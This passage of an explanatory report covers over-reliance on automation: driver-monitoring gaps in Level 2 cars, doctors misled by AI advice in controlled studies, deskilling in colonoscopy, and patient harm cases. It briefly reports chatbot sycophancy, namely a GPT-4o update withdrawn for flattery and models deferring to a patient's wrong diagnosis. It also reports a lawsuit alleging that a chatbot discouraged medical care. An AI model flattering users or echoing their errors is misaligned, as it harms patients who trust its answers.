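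Ford's systems met all of IIHS's requirements for these warnings. This is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because the driver in IIHS's test looked away continuously, while the driver in San Antonio kept glancing up. Consumer Reports also rated BlueCruise above most other Level 2 systems. A high rating shows that a system compares well with others on the chosen tests, but a driver may still be able to neglect the road.

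The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, does count repeated short looks away. The table compares its criteria with the NTSB's findings on the two Fords.

| | The Fords that crashed | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected when they total 10 seconds in 30 |
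| Look at the road that restarts the count | A fraction of a second | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone in the driver's line of sight | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for well over 10 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met these criteria should have detected his repeated looks away before the impact. It is uncertain whether another warning would have helped, since he had already received two. Unlike the main US ratings, Euro NCAP also tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds up to about 81 mph.

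### What has the NTSB asked for?

The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars that offer Level 2 automation. These systems would have to:

- warn drivers whose short looks away add up over time
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it
- time their warnings to keep looks away from the road short

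It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. It also asked Ford to limit speeding more strictly and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers can currently turn it off. In another letter, it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which is much faster than its emergency braking can handle.

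The NTSB requested replies within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. Progress on its earlier requests has been slow. In 2020, it asked NHTSA to work with SAE to develop standards for driver monitoring. In 2025, NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could do the work alone. NHTSA presented early research that November but had made no regulatory progress by the following March.

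The European Union has gone further by requiring new models to include systems that warn distracted drivers, starting in 2024, and it extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford also cover only new cars, so even if Ford followed them fully, many older cars would remain on the road with the same weaknesses.

### Do names and advertising mislead drivers?

Critics argue that some names overstate what the car can do. In 2020, Tesla began selling a system called "Full Self Driving" that could not drive the car by itself, while warning drivers in the owner's manual not to trust it too much, according to Streetsblog's *How automakers can stop humans from over relying on automated safety tech* (2022). Tesla has since added "Supervised" to the name.

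Many owners misjudge what their cars can do. IIHS surveyed regular users of Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. The NTSB reports that between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving, and that those who were more comfortable also did more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. According to CBT News' *IIHS Study*, users of all three systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

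The survey can't show that names caused these beliefs, because the systems differed and their owners may have too. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, while the Nissan and Tesla systems in the survey did not, and people who choose different makes may differ in other ways. Researchers could test the effect of names more fairly by showing people the same system under different names and asking what it can do.

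A more accurate name might help a new owner or someone renting the car. It would probably have been less help to the driver in San Antonio, who understood BlueCruise's functions and limits but still looked away.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Carmakers often present automation as an answer to road deaths, a claim Homendy says they should make very carefully. They have a reasonable case when the driver pays attention. The car keeps a steady distance and does not tire, and the driver can handle situations the car cannot. Reagan and colleagues cite research in which drivers using adaptive cruise control left longer gaps and braked more gently. LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

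This case depends on drivers staying attentive, and the road studies suggest that many do not. Researchers can use crash records to tell whether the benefits outweigh the distraction, but only if they compare similar cars on similar roads.

Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million on other roads, and drive the same distance on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that worked only on motorways and made driving no safer would have a rate of one per million. It would look 60 per cent safer than ordinary driving because motorways are safer.

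The car's other equipment can mislead in the same way, because cars with Level 2 systems usually have collision warnings and automatic emergency braking too. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports an IIHS comparison of Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without them. The reduction was 54 per cent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, so cruise control perhaps added five percentage points.

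Cars with partial automation had even larger reductions. But IIHS attributed these to other differences in the cars or their drivers, including the better headlights that came in the same package. People who pay for expensive safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

Insurance claims also leave it unclear whether partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, holds data from insurers that cover 85 per cent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS says the claims do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so minor bumps in town could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police-reported crashes of the same BMW and Nissan models in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She could not tell whether the system was on either, and IIHS found little evidence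 that partial automation prevents crashes.

These studies could have missed a modest benefit, because they cover older cars from two makers and people use Level 2 systems for only part of their driving. They also do not show that the cars crash more, as one might expect if drivers look away more. The car's steady steering and braking may make up for some of the lost attention. Current evidence gives buyers good reason to pay for automatic emergency braking, but much less reason to expect a car that also steers to be safer.

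## What happens to doctors' decisions when the AI is wrong?

In most experiments on medical AI, doctors have the scan or case notes in front of them, yet wrong advice leads many of them to a wrong answer. Drivers who rely too much on a car's automation, by contrast, often miss a hazard because they are looking elsewhere. Less experienced doctors are usually misled more often, but experts are misled too. Researchers plant most of the errors themselves and use old or invented cases, so these experiments cannot show how often patients come to harm.

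### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating helps doctors decide whether a woman needs a biopsy, another scan or nothing until her next screening.

For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the suggestions in advance. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

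| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group gave the correct rating only about one time in five. The very experienced group did better but still got more than half of these ratings wrong. Radiologists in that group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

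The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent compares radiologists' ratings when the advice was right with their ratings when it was wrong. It does not measure the harm of using the system, because some radiologists would presumably have misrated the same images alone. The figures measure the accuracy of ratings rather than missed cancers, although Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes the fall as a drop in cancer-detecting accuracy. A rating that is too low can delay a diagnosis, and one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high.

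In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the simulated system was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. This greatly affects the total number of mistakes. The inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy was about 62 per cent when 30 in 100 suggestions were wrong. If only five in 100 had been wrong, and the radiologists had reacted to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, it would have been about 77 per cent.

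Fewer ratings probably go wrong in practice than in the experiment. But radiologists are probably less wary when wrong suggestions are rare, so they may follow a wrong suggestion more readily than those in the experiment did.

Doctors may accept wrong advice from a colleague as readily as from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent. In Klingbeil and colleagues' money game, players relied more on advice labelled as AI, so the effect of the label probably depends on the task.

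### Cancers that the software does not mark

Software can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong.

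These are errors of omission. The study compared the same readers with and without the software, so it is more direct evidence of harm from AI than the drop in the mammogram experiment. But it was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If software missed ten cancers in 100, readers who behaved like this would find about four of those ten instead of seven. They would still find more cancers overall if the prompts helped them find at least four more of the other 90.

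### Chatbot advice with planted errors

A chatbot's diagnosis takes longer to check than a marked spot on a scan. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors handle a chatbot's advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

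Three doctors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time on the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). If so, one reason may be that some of them never looked at the advice.

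The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. If these doctors would have scored 80 per cent alone, the correct advice added about 5 points and the flawed set of advice took away about 7. If they would have scored 73 per cent alone, the flawed set did no harm on balance, and the whole gap reflects the benefit of good advice. The trial does show that bad advice can mislead doctors who have taken a course on AI, but every participant had taken the course, so it cannot show whether doctors who had not taken it would have done worse.

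*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, doctors who would make 20 wrong judgements in every 100 without the system would make about 25 with it. This effect is much smaller than the mammogram result, presumably in part because the analysis compared faulty advice with no advice.

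*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors had received AI training, and three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Doctors who also saw signals of how much to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Both groups received the errors, so the trial cannot show how much the errors lowered scores. It also cannot show whether newer models mislead doctors less, because the researchers planted the errors.

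### When the AI prevents more errors than it causes

AI can lead doctors into some mistakes while preventing many more. Spichak describes a 2023 study by Wang, Ding and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without AI to 96.4 per cent with it, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

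In every 100 diagnoses, the clinicians made 12.8 mistakes without the AI and 3.6 with it. Almost half of those 3.6, or fewer than two, came from automation bias. A clinic that dropped the AI to avoid these would go back to 12.8 mistakes. However, some patients whom the AI harms might have received the right diagnosis from a doctor working alone.

The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study also became more accurate with AI. But after seeing the AI's figure, they replaced their own correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

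The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because someone who makes an estimate from the same image twice, weeks apart, will not always give the same figure even without advice.

The 7 per cent rate for pathologists is measured across all decisions, so it depends partly on how often the AI is wrong and does not show that pathologists resist wrong advice better than radiologists do. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a doctor who would have been right about 80 of those 100 switches to the AI's answer on 40 of those 80. She has given up half of the correct answers she would have given on those images, but the rate across all images is only 4 per cent.

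Doctors can also move partway towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners used AI to help assess patients' risk of cancer. On average, the doctors moved their estimates 54 per cent of the way towards the AI's, well above the usual 30 per cent or so.

### Do doctors learn from their patients that the AI is wrong?

A doctor who follows a wrong prediction might still discover the error from how her patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with two experiments on doctors recruited through an international online platform.

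In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were wrong. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug was useless, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

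| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. At these recovery rates, that meant six or seven fewer recoveries per doctor, compared with one or two fewer among the patients labelled highly sensitive.

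The doctors' own choices made the error harder to see. They would typically have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the rest, only because they had given the drug to more patients in the first group. To detect the error, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. But the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

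Doctors might have thought the useless drug worked even without the AI's labels. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have got better anyway, and no doctors treated the same patients without labels. The labels do explain why doctors rated the drug about 20 points higher for one group of patients than for the other. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier study. Doctors with a better opinion of AI were not detectably more likely to follow the labels.

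Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that someone had tested the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons are a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Real patients, though, would have given them more information than a label.

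### Which doctors does wrong advice affect most?

Less experienced doctors tend to follow wrong advice more, but studies disagree about how well experience protects experts. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates fitted the case, and others were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Ten trainees were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

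In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table compares both studies with the mammogram experiment.

| Task | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
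|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Correct ratings with right and wrong advice | 79.7% and 19.8% | 82.3% and 45.5% |
| Choosing the next step in written breast-imaging cases | Correct choices with right and wrong advice | 77.3% and 45.3% | 90.7% and 89.3% |
| Reading brain scans that the AI wrongly flagged | Scans rated normal without and with the AI | 63.3% and 23.3% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

In two of the three studies, the most experienced readers were almost unaffected by wrong advice, possibly because the errors were easier to detect. The trainees read descriptions of the findings, and a low risk estimate obviously contradicts a description of a typical cancer. The right rating for an actual mammogram may be less clear. The groups were also so small that one or two unusual readers could explain the difference.

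The early-stage trainees made their most dangerous errors when the AI gave too low a risk estimate for a cancer. They chose the right next step in 48 per cent of these cases, compared with 92 per cent when the estimate fitted the case. They had some doubts about the AI's wrong estimates, in which their median confidence was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 when the AI was right. The advanced trainees' median confidence was 1 when the AI was wrong and 5 when it was right.

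Specialty may matter as much as years of practice. In research that Liu and colleagues review, both non-specialists and junior doctors agreed more often with wrong AI outputs. The doctors in the two drug experiments had worked for an average of 13 and 11 years, but they had never encountered the disease and had only the labels and outcomes to go on. A senior doctor working outside her field may therefore be nearly as easy to mislead as a trainee.

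Confidence has mixed effects. More self-assured pathology experts relied less on the AI, which helps if they are right. But senior doctors can dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with what they already think, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note.

Junior doctors also have more to gain from advice that is usually right, so relying on it more is not always a mistake. Trials of AI in colonoscopy give some evidence of this and also test what happens when doctors have to work without the AI again.

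### Do doctors lose skill by using AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

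In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

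The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often as before. But they found few in either period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

#### What else could explain the drop?

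The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

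The results with AI raise a further doubt. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports an adenoma detection rate of 25.3 per cent for examinations with AI. This is higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same period, but lower than the 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors' detection skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

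If the doctors had become worse, earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, pointed out that those trials compared AI-assisted examinations with unassisted ones, and that continuous use of AI may already have affected the doctors who did the unassisted ones. In the Polish data, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unassisted examinations from the same months, but to subtract 3.1 points compared with examinations from before AI was introduced.

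Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the software's prompts. That habit would also harm patients, but it might wear off sooner than a loss of skill. Sánchez cautions that the study cannot show what caused the change or how long it would last.

#### What did a later trial find?

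A later trial in Norway, in which Mori also took part, found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

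| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The Norwegian doctors had used it for about 134 examinations each on average, while the Polish study counted about 39 per doctor. If routine use quickly eroded skill, the Norwegian doctors' performance should have declined.

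The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors are especially likely to find with AI and may be the first ones they miss without it. The Norwegians gave up AI altogether, which may have made them more alert, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it from day to day.

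Only the less experienced Norwegian doctors found significantly more polyps while the AI was on, which fits the idea that juniors have more to gain. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), a much larger study, reports that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill in more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals.

#### Can trainees fail to learn in the first place?

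Trainees who use AI from the start may never acquire clinical skills of their own, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". In their example, a medical student always asks a chatbot for the possible causes of a patient's breathlessness, so he never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. An experienced doctor who gets out of practice can still draw on what she once knew.

The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring, because the less experienced doctors did no worse after the AI was removed. But they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge any of those three individually.

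## Which patients have been harmed?

Patients have been harmed after they or their clinicians used an AI system, but there is rarely good evidence that someone relied on it too much. None of the five cases in the table clearly meets all four conditions for harm from over-reliance. The case of a man who poisoned himself with bromide comes closest.

| Case | Type of source | Did the system err? | Could the person have noticed? | Did they fail to check? | Would a check have prevented harm? |
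|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False diabetes record | Press account | Yes | Yes | No, according to the NHS | Yes, but the harm was slight |
| Sepsis alert | Press account | Unclear | Yes | No, a nurse checked | No harm followed |
| Sinus surgery | Regulator's reports and lawsuits | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bromide poisoning | Published case report | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
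| Pulmonary embolism | Lawsuit | Alleged | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged |

A published case report is the strongest source because it comes from doctors who treated the patient. Regulators accept reports that nobody has verified, a lawsuit gives one side's version, and a press account depends on who agreed to talk.

### A false record of diabetes

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the invitation probably resulted from a summary in his medical record. Annie, an AI tool that helps general practices process incoming documents, had generated the summary.

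The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted this and described chest pain from probable heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and the doses of several drugs he was not taking. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on Care Road in "Health City".

Anyone who read the summary closely could have seen that something was wrong. An NHS representative said that an employee did notice the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. If that is right, the case does not meet the third condition, because the employee did check the summary. The NHS has an interest in this explanation, and Annie's maker, Anima Health, did not answer Nolan's questions. Another NHS worker argued that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

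The man worried briefly, and the next day a nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis. A false entry could do more harm to a patient too ill or confused to contradict it.

### A sepsis alert and a nurse who refused

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a near miss at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a few years earlier. An elderly woman arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis. The nurse in charge told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

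Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, so a large amount might have ended up in her lungs. When he objected, the nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This case does not count as harm from over-reliance, because Hart checked and the woman came to no harm. The AI alert may also have been right. If the woman did have sepsis, the mistake was to apply the usual treatment to a patient with failing kidneys. The story also comes mainly from Hart. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

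Hart needed very little time to look at the patient, but he had to defy the nurse in charge to act on what he saw. A less confident nurse might have noticed the catheter and still given the fluids.

### Injuries during sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the change.

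In the roughly three years before it, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the roughly four years after, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

That is about nine times as many reports per year. Growing use could explain the whole increase only if surgeons were doing about nine times as many operations with the system, and Reuters doesn't report the number of operations. People may also have become more likely to report problems.

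Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were, which would be a device fault. If a surgeon could have noticed the error, for example by comparing the camera view with the position on the screen, but didn't check, that would also be over-reliance. The reports don't establish that either happened. The FDA warns that they often lack detail and cannot by themselves show who or what was to blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that it caused any injury.

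The two patients who had strokes had the same surgeon, and both are suing in Texas. One patient, Erin Ralph, alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to records the surgeon kept, he did not realise how close he was to the carotid artery. A court order prevented Reuters from examining those records. If the lawyer is right, the surgeon may well have trusted the screen, but this does not show that he could have known it was wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were continuing in February 2026.

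### Bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

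The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but too much of it causes psychosis and other symptoms. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

His doctors never saw the conversation, but they inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

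Whether the system was wrong depends on what the man asked. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought the answer he read was probably about such a use. If so, the answer was correct and he misapplied it. If he had asked about food, the answer was dangerously wrong. Either way, he could have learned that bromide is poisonous by searching for it or asking a pharmacist, and he would then probably not have eaten it. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have made him more confident in his experiment.

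When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users should not rely on the output as their only source.

### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026. He alleges that advice from ChatGPT in 2025 kept him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him.

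According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and he says the chatbot advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably not dangerous. He was in hospital the next day. He says his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused his embolism. He also alleges that the chatbot later urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors recommended.

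Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). He wants damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help. He also asked the court to pause the rollout of OpenAI's health product until outsiders audit its safety.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. The public record contains no ruling on the claims so far.

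If the allegations are true, the system erred and serious harm followed. The second condition is harder to judge. Winters says the chatbot at first told him to consult a professional but later stopped doing so, which means he had once received good advice about how to check. But he could hardly have told from the reply itself that tenderness in the groin can be a sign of a clot. Patients often have to see a doctor to check medical advice, and Winters says the chatbot advised him to stay at home.

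The conversations could settle part of this if the court sees them, because they would show whether Winters described all his symptoms and whether the chatbot repeated his own view of them. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to that model because it made the model too flattering.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-4o answered exam cases after talking to a simulated patient. It got 82.3 per cent right when the patient described the symptoms neutrally and 73.8 per cent right when the patient was set on a wrong diagnosis. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 64.0 to 25.0 per cent, no better than guessing among the four answers.

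The parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose filed a separate suit against OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances.

### How well do people use chatbots to decide what care they need?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots make people's decisions worse on the whole, which individual cases cannot show. Each of the 1,298 participants, all UK adults, read up to two of ten descriptions of medical problems written by doctors. They then chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

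The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally use at home. Most of those without a model searched the web or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition no more than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care no more than 44.2 per cent of the time. They chose the right level of care about as often as people without a model, and were less likely than those people to name a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

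The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, but in roughly half of these the participant left it out of the final answer. This is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance, which does not seem to have been the main problem. The participants did have a hard choice, because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message also left out some of the necessary information.

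In a few conversations, following the chatbot's advice would have been dangerous. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

#### Do newer systems do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have appeared since. Newer systems can also ask for missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more detail before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28 per cent more accurate.

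In 517 cases, clinicians also suggested diagnoses after reading the same conversations, and the chatbot's lists were more accurate than theirs. The researchers, who work for Google, judged accuracy against the diagnoses that patients said they had received. The clinicians could not examine the patients or ask their own questions, so the comparison does not show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a clinician in an ordinary appointment. The results also do not show whether people went on to choose the right care or noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

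Tests of the advice itself have produced confusing results. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies.

That figure rests on only four of the 60 cases, two of severe asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out. The chatbot also had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the same four cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

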